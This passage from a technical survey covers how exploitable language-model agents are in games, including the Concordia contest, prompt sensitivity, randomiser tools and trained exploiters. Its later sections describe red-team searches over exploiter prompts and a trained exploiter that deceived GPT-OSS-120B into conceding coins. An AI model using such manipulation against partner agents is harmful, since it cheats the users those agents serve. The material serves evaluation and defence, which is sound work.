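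*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu et al., 2025) avoids this choice by using coarse correlated equilibria. It finds the equilibrium that players would lose most by leaving, and rates each policy by how a player's payoff would change if it committed to that policy instead. A series of linear programs gives unique ratings that duplicate policies do not affect. For our three policies, the equilibrium has both players use tit-for-tat about 40% of the time. The rest of the time, one always cooperates while the other always defects, with the roles assigned at random. Always-defect and tit-for-tat tie at −3.3, and always-cooperate gets −6.0. This equilibrium requires a shared signal, so the tie does not predict how either policy would fare among independently built agents.

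### The Concordia contest

The best-documented population test for language-model agents is a contest held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report the results. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which agents describe what they want to do and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. The contest had five kinds of situation:

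- friends choosing a pub;
- merchants haggling over fruit;
- workers deciding whether to strike;
- villages negotiating an alliance against raiders;
- a reality show whose contestants play games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

All 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and competed by writing the code around it. They could practise on public scenarios, but the final test used 14 that they had not seen. Copies of the tested agent outnumbered the background players in "resident" scenarios, while the tested agent was in the minority in "visitor" scenarios. The organisers wrote background players to resemble human types, such as naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators. Most populations offered opportunities to cooperate, but some did not, to test whether agents could protect themselves.

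The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario (0) to the highest (1). Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a "rational agent". Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered expected scores by 10 to 20 percentage points each. The lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, the ability most relevant to exploitation. But the score measures how well agents achieved mutual gains, so a low score can also result from failed coordination or a model losing track of its task.

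The ranking changed with the partners. After a first phase with 26 agents, the top five and the baseline played one another. The agent with the highest Elo rating in the first phase finished last of these six, and the agent that had been fourth finished first. Three voting methods also ranked that agent first, but they put the former leader fourth.

Two agents tried to detect and cooperate with copies of themselves, which should help in resident scenarios, but they ranked only 20th and 23rd. Several participants reported much higher scores during practice than in the final test, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. They also caution that 14 scenarios and a single language model cover only a small part of what agents may encounter.

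### Weaknesses outside the population

For any population, the agent's worst payoff within it is at least as high as its true worst payoff:

$$\min_{\sigma\in\Sigma}u_i(\pi,\sigma)\;\ge\;\min_{\sigma}u_i(\pi,\sigma).$$

No partner in the set can gain more than a best response would. One bad result therefore proves a weakness, but good results against every partner in the set don't rule out worse results against other partners. Adding partners to the set can lower the worst payoff but never raise it, while the mean payoff can move in either direction.

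The prober's worst payoff against its three partners is 10, which equals its security value, and the late defector does not exploit it either, since both players earn 27. But the prober does worse against a partner that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. The prober defects in round one, meets retaliation in round two and mistakes its partner for tit-for-tat. It then cooperates through round nine while its partner keeps defecting. The prober ends with 6 points and its partner with 41. Compared with mutual cooperation, the partner gains 11 points and the prober loses 24.

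A loss proves a weakness only if it is larger than the sampling error. In the rock-paper-scissors population, a player that chose uniformly at random appeared to lose about 9 points per match to its best opponent, although its true exploitability is zero. Taking the highest of 43 noisy results biases the estimate upward. Replaying the match against that opponent with fresh random draws removes this bias.

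Regret has an additional source of error because it requires the best achievable payoff against each partner, and evaluators often substitute the best result among the agents they tested. If they tested only our three simple policies, the best result against tit-for-tat is 30 instead of 32, and always-defect's regret falls from 18 to 16. Regret calculated this way can be too low even for the partners in the population.

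## What counts as the policy of a language-model agent

Testing an agent against a set of partners only makes sense if it is the same agent in every match. For a program such as tit-for-tat, running the same code is enough to ensure this. A language model's play also depends on the text around the game, parts of which may be written by the developer, the user and the partner.

### From text to moves

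A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) after any text, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Software called a scaffold connects the model to the game. It describes the game to the model in text, runs any tools the model calls, and reads a move from the model's reply. For a given configuration $c$ of the whole system, the agent's policy is

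$$\pi_c(a\mid h)=\sum_{y\,:\,A(y)=a}P_c\big(y\mid x(h)\big).$$

Here $x(h)$ is the text the model receives after history $h$, and $P_c(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it then produces the output $y$, which includes any reasoning and tool calls. $A(y)$ is the move the scaffold extracts from $y$.

The table lists what makes up the configuration and how a tester could treat each part.

| Part of the configuration | Usual treatment in a test | How a partner might influence it |
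|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers learned in training | Hold fixed, and treat a new version as a new policy | By playing games that the developer later trains on |
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions | Hold fixed as deployed | Usually cannot, but may find out what it says |
| User's instructions | Average over what users are likely to write | By choosing which users to deal with |
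| Scaffold | Hold fixed, including its limits and its handling of unreadable replies | Usually cannot |
| Tools | Fix the list and the descriptions, and average over random results | By writing a web page or file that a tool returns |
| Memory | Start each game from the same state, or treat linked games as one | Through its own moves and messages |
| Reasoning budget, how much the model may write before answering | Hold fixed | By imposing a deadline |
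| Sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is | Fix the setting and average over the draws | Usually cannot |

A language-model agent's policy can depend on small technical settings, such as its token limit. For *Do Language Models Mix?*, Joshua Foster first limited replies to 16,384 tokens, and the model Qwen3.8 27B hit that limit in 285 of 3,024 game replies. He doubled the model's limit and replaced unreadable replies with new ones. A deployed agent that hit its limit might instead miss its turn, and it would then have a different policy.

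### The partner's text and the agent's memory

The partner's moves and messages become part of the agent's input, so a threat that makes the agent concede does not change its policy. The policy already included conceding after that threat, just as tit-for-tat includes defecting after a defection.

The scaffold determines how much of the past the model sees. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had copies of seven models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, showing them between 0 and 80 past rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 20.6% when it saw 80. Replacing the real history with an equally long record of cooperation restored much of the cooperation, so length alone was not the cause. These results do not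 show whether an agent is more exploitable with a short or a long history, because both players' memories changed together.

Memory can also make an agent predictable. Foster asked six models to pick one of two letters with equal probability ten times in a row while seeing their earlier picks. Five of them chose each letter about half the time, but switched letters from one pick to the next 80% to 99% of the time. If an agent did this in ordinary matching pennies, an opponent that bet on a switch would win at least 80% of the rounds after the first.

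Memory that persists between games changes how the agent starts the next one. Suppose a tit-for-tat agent plays two ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the same partner. If its memory is reset between games, the partner can defect in the last round of each and gain 4 over mutual cooperation across the two games. If it instead starts the second game by copying the partner's last move, the two games become one 20-round game, and the partner can gain only 2. An evaluator should therefore test games linked by memory together. If the agent carries memories from one partner to another, the evaluator has to test its learning rule, as with any agent that adapts.

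### One model, many policies

A model can play the same game differently when the wording changes. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) defines an agent as strategically robust if its action probabilities stay the same under any rewording that preserves the payoffs.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, varied the format of the prompt in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as ours. They told each agent, in prose, a bulleted list or a table, that it was strategic and aimed to maximise its payoff. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

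Against a partner that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose. This is the largest difference the payoffs allow, so GPT-5.2 must have defected almost every time with the table and cooperated almost every time with the prose. Its regret against this partner over ten rounds was therefore about 0 with the table and 20 with the prose. Changing how the scaffold laid out past moves had much less effect.

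A model's play can also change with the names of the actions or the scale of the payoffs. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models almost always cooperated when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, but mixed the two erratically when they were renamed Circle and Square. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying every payoff by the same number changed how often models cooperated, even though it doesn't change the players' preferences.

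Some rewordings have little effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a public goods game as a community project, and Llama 3.3 70B still contributed about 94% of its money. The less cooperative o1-mini contributed somewhat more than before but still tended to defect. This check used a single run of the new wording.

### Average and worst case over prompts

If an agent may run under several prompts, its exploitability depends on what the partner knows about them. Suppose that in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays tit-for-tat under nine prompts out of ten and always cooperates under the tenth. Let $\mu(c)$ be the probability of prompt $c$. The table gives the partner's gain over mutual cooperation.

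| Partner's position | Partner's best expected payoff | Gain in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the prompt | $\max_\sigma\sum_c\mu(c)\,u_j(\pi_c,\sigma)$ | 2.7 |
| Knows the prompt | $\sum_c\mu(c)\max_\sigma u_j(\pi_c,\sigma)$ | 3.8 |
| Can choose the prompt | $\max_c\max_\sigma u_j(\pi_c,\sigma)$ | 20 |

A partner that doesn't know the prompt does best by defecting in round one, cooperating in round two and seeing whether the agent retaliates. It earns 31 against tit-for-tat or 48 against the unconditional cooperator.

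The first row corresponds to averaging the agent's behaviour before looking for a best response, which can hide a serious weakness. When matching and mismatching pennies were equally rewarding in Foster's experiment, Gemma 4 31B, as the player who wants to match, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies. Foster listed each action first in half the prompts, so the model chose each action exactly 50% of the time overall, as equilibrium requires, but an opponent that knew the order could have won every time.

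The average score across prompts is a reasonable measure when partners cannot affect the prompt. The worst-case score is more relevant if a partner writes part of the prompt or can approach many agents and pick the weakest, but it depends on how many prompts the evaluator tries. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave more distinct answers to a question as the researchers added paraphrases. That experiment used ordinary benchmark questions, but the same problem arises in games. A worst-case score should therefore come with the list of prompts tried.

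The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that this sensitivity to context severely limits what experiments with simple games can show. Models may also recognise a famous game or realise that they are being tested, and what looks like cooperation may be strategic incompetence. The post recommends measuring individual properties, including exploitability, across many different tasks and checking the resulting predictions in simulated scenarios.

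The 2026 results support the concern about context. There is also some evidence that models recognise the games. In one version of Foster's game, 42% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's replies in one role mentioned the economists who designed the game. The claim that models are not very strategic is harder to defend. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs but no story, and on average they chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time. But showing payoffs also made several models more selfish than in realistic scenarios, so good strategic play in a bare game may not predict behaviour elsewhere.

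### How a randomiser changes exploitability

Foster's experiment shows how much a single tool can matter. It used asymmetric matching pennies, in which Row wants to match. With a base prize of \$100, the payoffs, with Row's first, are:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $100k$, 100 | 100, 200 |
| Row plays Bottom | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |

The multiplier $k$ was 2, 4 or 8. The game is constant-sum when $k=2$ and general-sum otherwise. In equilibrium, each player makes the other indifferent, so Row plays Top half the time whatever $k$ is, and Column plays Left with probability $1/k$.

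Six models played both roles, and each decision began a new conversation. The prizes were hypothetical. Foster labeled the actions with neutral letters and used 12 versions of each prompt to vary the letters and their order. He collected 40 replies per version from each of three open-weight models and 10 from each of three commercial ones.

The models' choices varied with their own prizes, as people's do. When $k=8$, they chose Top as Row in 95% to 99.7% of replies. Every reply Foster read from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 calculated the equilibrium probabilities correctly, then argued for a single action. One Gemma 4 reply gave the reason "since I have to pick one".

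To measure exploitability, Foster used half the replies to each prompt to choose the opponent's action and the other half to score it. He then repeated the experiment, giving the models an optional tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The gains below are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over all versions of the game.

| Model | Gain without the tool | Gain with the tool | Decisions using the tool when $k$ was 4 or 8 |
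|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 62% |

The weights were the same in both columns, so a score for a model without a randomiser does not apply to an agent that has one. With the randomiser, the gains against Haiku and Luna were not statistically distinguishable from zero. But an opponent that knew their exact probabilities might still have gained up to 14.3% against Haiku and 18.5% against Luna.

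Having the tool does not ensure that a model uses it well. When Foster told models what probabilities to use, all six came close to them with the tool. When the models chose their own strategy, Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions at $k=2$ but rarely at higher values of $k$, where it continued to play Top almost every time as Row. Raising the temperature is not a good substitute, because it pushed immediate answers towards equal odds even when the equilibrium odds were unequal.

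These are the opponent's gains, which can be very different from the agent's losses. The next table gives both, relative to equilibrium, for three predictable agents when $k=8$ and the base prize is \$100.

| Agent's policy | Opponent's best reply | Opponent's gain | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Left, as Column | Top | \$612.50 (327%) | \$50 |
| Always Right, as Column | Bottom | \$12.50 (7%) | \$50 |
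| Always Top, as Row | Right | \$50 (33%) | \$87.50 |

This helps explain the ranking. Without the tool, Nemotron usually chose the first-listed action as Column, so it often played Left when that was extremely profitable for Row. Gemini always played Right when $k$ was 4 or 8, which was just as predictable but gave its opponent much less to gain.

Foster defined these analyses after reading the replies. Splitting the replies guards against fitting the opponent to noise, but Foster could still have chosen a measure that gave interesting results. Models with the tool also received a description of it and could continue writing after using it, so the random number wasn't the only thing the experiment changed. The evidence that access to the tool reduced predictability is still strong, since the drop was large for most models. The exact percentages apply only to this game and these prompts.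 If many users deploy the same model with similar prompts, an opponent can learn from one copy how to exploit the others.

### Whose payoffs count

A model that always plays Left may be choosing to help the other player. When $k=8$, the players earn \$900 in total if Row plays Top and Column plays Left, and \$300 otherwise. Foster's prompt did not tell models to maximise their own earnings. All ten of the Haiku replies he read that chose Left as Column cited higher joint earnings as the reason for breaking a tie that way.

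*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether models would knowingly give up some of their own payoff. An agent could answer a question for its own reward or accept a lower payoff to discover a hidden danger facing another agent. In one version, looking for the danger reduced the agent's payoff by 0.45, including the reward it gave up, before it received any share of the resulting team benefit of 1. An agent entitled to 40% of that benefit would lose 0.05 overall by helping, while the other agent would gain 0.60.

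When helping meant a loss like this, Claude Fable 5 still helped in 97.9% of decisions and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when it would lose 0.05 and always helped when it would gain 0.05. In some of their explanations, the Claude models acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. But Fable helped less often in the full game, where the other agent was not scripted. There it helped in 55.6% of cases when looking for the danger was free and never when the fee was 0.40.

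We can include such concern for others in the payoffs. Suppose an agent values each unit of its partner's payoff at $w$ units of its own, so its payoff becomes $u_i+w\,u_j$. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, this agent does better by cooperating than by defecting if $w$ is above 1/4 when its partner defects, and if $w$ is above 2/3 when its partner cooperates. An agent with $w=1$ should therefore always cooperate. If its partner defects instead of cooperating, the agent loses 1 under its modified payoffs and 3 under the original ones.

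Testers often try to avoid this complication by stating the agent's goal in the prompt. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tells agents to accumulate points and says that score is the only measure of performance. Models don't always comply. According to *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude continued to favour the group even when prompted to be selfish. Developers can also train agents to have particular aims, as in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025).

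Another approach is to infer the agent's aims from its play. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) jointly estimates how much a language model values its own payoff, others' payoffs, equality and the environment, and how far its choices depart from those values through limited planning, habit or random error. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict play in three social dilemmas, but decision models fitted to one dilemma helped predict behaviour in the others.

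Inferred preferences can help distinguish a gift from a mistake, but they are a poor basis for measuring loss, because if we explain every concession as something the agent wanted, no agent can be exploited. When an agent acts for an owner, the owner's payoffs are the ones that matter. Consider again the agent that accepts 31 of the 100 units. If its owner told it to be generous because the partner is her brother, she may have lost nothing she cared about. If the generosity came from training and she didn't know about it, she has lost 19 units compared with an even split, even if the agent acted as its developer intended.

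## Estimating exploitability by training or searching for an exploiter

Partner gain and own loss both depend on the partner's best response to the agent. In the small games used so far, we could find that response by hand. For a language-model agent that negotiates in free text, an evaluator has to train an exploiter or search for one, and can rarely be sure that no other partner would do better.

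### When the best response is computable

If both players move once, we only have to compare the partner's actions. In a repeated game, we can work backwards from the last round. Suppose the agent plays tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. Let $V_n(C)$ be the most the partner can earn in the last $n$ rounds if tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, and $V_n(D)$ the most it can earn if tit-for-tat is about to defect. Both are zero when $n=0$, and otherwise

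$$V_n(C)=\max\{3+V_{n-1}(C),\;5+V_{n-1}(D)\},\qquad V_n(D)=\max\{V_{n-1}(C),\;1+V_{n-1}(D)\}.$$

The first option in each pair of braces is to cooperate and the second is to defect. With one round left, $V_1(C)=5$ and $V_1(D)=1$. With two rounds left, $V_2(C)=8$ and $V_2(D)=5$, and each further round adds 3 to both values. So $V_{10}(C)=32$, the figure used in earlier sections. The calculation needs only 20 values, although the partner has 1,024 possible sequences of moves.

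This works because tit-for-tat remembers only one move. An agent that remembers the last $k$ rounds can be in $4^k$ situations, so the best response stays computable for small $k$, even if the game has no fixed end. A language model that sees the last 80 rounds could be in about $10^{48}$ situations, which is too many to enumerate.

Games with hidden information, such as poker, also need perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they have seen or done. A player with perfect recall can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each hidden situation is, given the other side's policy, and then plan backwards as before. Li and colleagues compute exact best responses in their small games with a linear program in "sequence form". Its variables describe how likely a player is to make each sequence of its own moves, so the program's size grows with the game tree instead of with the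 far larger number of pure policies.

Exact methods must still cover the whole game tree, which is infeasible for no-limit hold'em. *Approximate exploitability* puts the game's size at around $10^{160}$ decision points.

Free text makes the search for an exploiter even harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a partner can write $10^{250}$ different 50-token messages, and the agent may react differently to each. The evaluator also can't read the probability of a move from the model, because that probability is a sum over every piece of reasoning that could lead to the move. The only practical method is to play games and average the results, so even one partner's payoff is an estimate.

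An evaluator can simplify the search by limiting the strategies available to the partner. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) has each negotiator choose only an instruction about tone, such as calm or assertive, and leaves the wording to a language model. The payoffs then fit in a table. Starting from four instructions, the method added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic" in turn, each as an approximate best response to the previous mixture of instructions. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) searches over written guidelines for a debate by analysing the other side's weaknesses, generating varied guidelines and keeping the one with the highest payoff. Both methods find the best of the candidates they generate, so a partner using a strategy outside that set may do better.

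### Learned exploiters give lower bounds

Once the agent's policy is fixed, the partner faces an ordinary single-player learning problem, so standard reinforcement learning can train an exploiter. If training produces the policy $\hat\sigma$, then

$$u_j(\pi,\hat\sigma)-b_j\;\le\;\max_{\sigma}u_j(\pi,\sigma)-b_j.$$

The exploiter's gain is therefore a lower bound on partner gain. In a zero-sum game it is also a lower bound on the agent's loss, but in a general-sum game an imperfect exploiter can make own loss look too large or too small. Suppose a half-trained exploiter alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-tat for ten rounds. Each player earns 25, so the agent loses 5 relative to mutual cooperation. Against the true best response it loses only 3. If the exploiter had learned nothing and always cooperated, the estimated loss would be 0.

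*Approximate exploitability* trains its exploiters in the style of AlphaZero, which learns board games by combining a neural network with search. Before each move, the exploiter simulates many continuations in which the other side follows its fixed policy. The network guides which moves to explore, estimates the outcome wherever a simulation stops, and is trained on the search results. In games with hidden cards, each simulation starts from a deal sampled using the probabilities implied by the fixed policy. The exploiter therefore needs full knowledge of that policy.

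The researchers checked the method on simple policies whose exact scores they could calculate. The table gives results for no-limit hold'em with a reduced set of bets, in big blinds per game, summed over both seats. The last column gives results for local best response, an older poker method that looks ahead a short way and then applies a hand-written rule.

| Fixed policy | Exact score | Learned exploiter | Local best response |
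|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The learned exploiter missed nearly a third of the always-call policy's exploitability, and local best response missed over a third of the random policy's. An evaluator should therefore try several kinds of exploiter and report the highest gain that retesting confirms. Giving an exploiter more options does not always help, since local best response sometimes did better when it could only fold or call than when it could also raise.

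A failed search is weak evidence that an agent is robust. In chess, the learned exploiter beat an AlphaZero-style agent saved early in its training but not later versions. The researchers think this happened because the exploiter never won a game against them and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, the same method beat an agent that won every game against two established Go programs. The exploiter steered the game into positions where the agent passed too early and lost under the computer's scoring rules, although human players would have counted it as a win for the agent.

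The amount of training an exploiter needs also indicates how hard an agent is to exploit. A strong chess program with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as one that always resigns, but is much harder to exploit. In Go, finding the exploit took longer when the target agent searched more before each move.

Other work uses learned exploiters to track an agent's progress. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains exploiters against saved versions of Solly, a program that plays liar's poker. They won about 1 unit per round from an early version and 0.25 from later ones. The paper treats these winnings as lower bounds on Solly's exploitability. Solly probably became less exploitable, but its remaining weaknesses may also have become harder for this type of exploiter to find. A positive lower bound is enough to reject a claim of equilibrium play. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained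 exploiters eventually won more than half their games against every policy tested, so none of the policies was an exact equilibrium.

### Exploiters for large general-sum games

In a large negotiation, calculating the exact probabilities of the other side's hidden information takes too much computation. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes generative best response (GenBR) for such games. AlphaZero estimates good moves and outcomes, and GenBR adds a network that predicts the hidden information from what the player can see.

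At the start of each training game, GenBR draws the other side's policy from a fixed mixture. Before each of its moves, it samples a possible hidden state from the new network, updates its belief about which policy it is facing, and simulates the rest of the game. It repeats this many times and plays the move it explored most. It then trains all three networks on the finished games.

GenBR was tested on Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players with private values take turns proposing how to divide five to seven items. The first player alone can face about $1.3\times10^{13}$ distinguishable situations. GenBR's search did well within a few games. A standard learning algorithm without search took far longer to match it against weak opponents, and still had not matched it against the strongest opponent after 20,000 games. An evaluator who used only the standard algorithm would have underestimated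 the strongest opponent's exploitability.

The same paper shows why general-sum results need a baseline. It concludes that an agent trained by self-play exploited human participants most. The agent averaged 6.50 points and the people who played it averaged 5.86, but people playing each other averaged 6.93. The agent scored 0.43 below that baseline and its partners scored 1.07 below it, so by the definitions used here the agent damaged its partners without exploiting them.

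### Search budgets and selection bias

A limited search makes an agent look too robust. Noise can have the opposite effect, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate tends to keep one that was lucky. Suppose an evaluator tries 12 prompts for an exploiter in the negotiation over 100 units, and each has a true average of 20. If scores in single games have a standard deviation of 10 and each prompt is tested in four games, the standard error of each measured average is 5. The highest of the 12 measured averages will typically be about 28, and with 60 prompts it will be about 32, even though all the prompts exploit the agent equally well.

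As before, the remedy is to retest on new games. If the chosen exploiter averages $\bar u_j$ over $n$ of them with standard deviation $s$, then

$$\bar u_j-t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}-b_j$$

is a lower confidence limit for partner gain, where $t$ is about 1.73 for 20 games and 95% confidence. If the baseline $b_j$ also comes from sampled games, the limit has to allow for the error in that too.

Retesting an exploiter removes luck from its score but doesn't correct for a weak search, so evaluators should report the search budget with the score, including the exploiter's model and starting point, the number of candidates and games, and what the exploiter could see. When comparing agents, evaluators should run a fresh search of the same size against each one.

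### A search over the exploiter's prompts

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, search for partners that exploit language-model agents by changing only the partner's prompt. They adapted their algorithm from Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method for finding prompts that make a model break its rules:

1. Start with a pool of prompts for the exploiter.
2. Write several variants of each prompt.
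3. Have each variant play a number of games against the fixed agent, and average the exploiter's surplus.
4. Keep the variants with the highest averages as the new pool, and go back to step 2.

After the last round, the prompt with the highest average became the exploiter's prompt. With four prompts in the pool and three variants of each per round, the search could try up to 60 prompts in five rounds. The exploiter was always GPT-5.2. Since the search used only the surplus, nobody had to decide which messages counted as manipulation. Wang and colleagues then played 20 new games with the original prompt and 20 with the optimised one.

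They used four games, each with up to ten turns for messages and moves:

- the negotiation over 100 units, with a cost of 30 for each side;
- a first-price auction, where both bidders value the item at 30 and the higher sealed bid wins and pays its own price;
- a trade in which the exploiter is the buyer, values a service at 80, and the agent's cost of providing it is 40;
- a public project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each player, with contributions refunded if they fall short.

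The table gives the exploiter's average surplus before and after the search. The last row shows the most the exploiter could earn under the rules if the agent made the worst possible choices.

| Agent | Negotiation | Auction | Trade | Public project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 → 65 | 12.2 → 29.15 | 29.1 → 60.26 | 14.5 → 70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21 → 64.45 | 14.49 → 20.49 | 25.65 → 48.75 | 21 → 45.5 |
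| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 → 57.85 | 6.8 → 24.05 | 24.55 → 48.5 | 17.25 → 39 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22 → 55.25 | 9.15 → 27.6 | 24.8 → 45.25 | 16 → 37.75 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 → 42.4 | 4.45 → 27.35 | 19.68 → 40.5 | 19.75 → 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 → 39.1 | 7.62 → 16.8 | 17.85 → 36.75 | 16.5 → 31.3 |
| Most possible | 70 | 30 | 80 | 70 |

The search raised the exploiter's surplus in all 24 cases, and in some of them the lower bound is close to the true value. Against GPT-OSS-120B in the negotiation, a perfect exploiter could earn only 5 more. In the public project, the exploiter reached the maximum possible value of 70 by getting GPT-OSS-120B to pay the whole cost.

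### What the exploiter took in the negotiation

A deal in the negotiation creates a surplus of 40, so an exploiter that averages more than 40 must have led the agent to accept deals that were worse for it than no deal. The next table shows the results for both sides. The last column is the agent's surplus after Wang and colleagues added defensive rules to its prompt.

| Agent | Exploiter's surplus | Agent's surplus | Total | Agent's surplus with added rules |
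|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65 | −25 | 40 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.45 | −24.45 | 40 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 40 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 40 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 40 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 26 | 9.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B accepted a share of 5 in every game, although its cost was 30. The exploiter gained 44.5 from the search, of which 19.5 came from taking the rest of the surplus and 25 from pushing the agent's payoff below zero. Every equilibrium of the negotiation gives the agent a payoff between 0 and 40, so its loss is at least 25 whichever equilibrium we use.

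GPT-5.2 averaged −13.1 against the exploiter, which averaged 39.1. The exploiter's average alone would also be compatible with an equilibrium in which it takes nearly everything and GPT-5.2 still nets 0.9. The two averages add up to 26, as they would if 13 of the 20 games ended in a deal. In those 13, the exploiter would have netted about 60 and GPT-5.2 about −20. GPT-5.2 seems to have refused about a third of the time and accepted terms worse than no deal in the rest. If all the games before the search ended in agreement, GPT-5.2 had been earning 19.75. Its average then fell by 32.85 while the exploiter's rose by 18.85, and the remaining 14 went to neither side because some games ended without a deal.

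Wang and colleagues report confidence intervals for the increase in the exploiter's surplus, but centre them on its surplus after the search. For GPT-5.2, the increase is 18.85, but the interval runs from 25.28 to 52.92, with a midpoint of 39.1. Its width is about what 13 deals near 60 and seven failures would produce. If the results before the search varied little, an interval for the increase would run from about 5 to 33. The intervals for the effect of the defensive rules are centred correctly but look too narrow. The one for Qwen3-32B has zero width, even though the agent's results varied before the rules were added.

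In the trade and the public project, an exploiter's average above 40 again means that the agent lost money on average. This happened to five of the six agents in the trade and two in the public project. Lower averages do not rule out a loss, as GPT-5.2's negotiation results show. In the auction, by contrast, an agent that bids less than 30 cannot lose money. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the exploiter won with bids averaging about 1, so the agent could have earned nearly 29 by bidding slightly more. The agent therefore had a large regret but no security shortfall, since it still got the 0 it could guarantee.

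To write the defensive rules, Wang and colleagues collected the games in which the agent had ended below zero or, in the auction, the exploiter had earned at least 25. The agent's own model summarised its mistakes in these games as a short list, which they put at the start of the agent's prompt. Against the same exploiter, every agent's average surplus in the negotiation became positive. Average surpluses in the trade and the public project also became positive, and the exploiter no longer earned 25 or more in any auction.

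This shows that the rules stopped attacks the agent had already faced. An agent with new rules is a new policy, so measuring its exploitability requires a new search. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the agents mostly held up against re-optimised exploiters, though a minority of cases needed further rounds of attack and repair. The rules may also make the agent do worse with ordinary partners. An agent that refused every offer would move from −25 to 0 while giving up about 20 with an ordinary partner, so the agents with added rules should also be tested against the original, unoptimised partner.

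### Training the exploiter's weights

Piche and colleagues trained an exploiter instead of searching for a prompt. Their game, Trust-and-Split, lasts ten rounds. In each round, each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, then both request a number of coins at the same time. If the requests exceed ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their requests.

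The players' combined payoff is highest if the one with the winning hand takes all the coins, which gives each player an average of 50 per round. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins and averages 27.5.

The exploiter, Qwen-2.5-7B, was trained only on its own reward against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort. It did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to earn more at GPT-OSS-120B's expense, and the gap kept growing. In some games it claimed that scissors beats rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed. These results are averages of three training runs, each of which took about 56 hours on one GPU. A single run against GPT-5 nano found a similar weakness after about 150 steps and cost an additional \$300 in fees. The number of steps is a rough measure of how hard each agent is to exploit, but one run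 is too few for a firm comparison.

Piche and colleagues then tested agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes account of how an action affects the partner. It gives the agent's action in round $t$ a credit of

$$A^i_t+\beta\gamma\,A^j_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^i_k.$$

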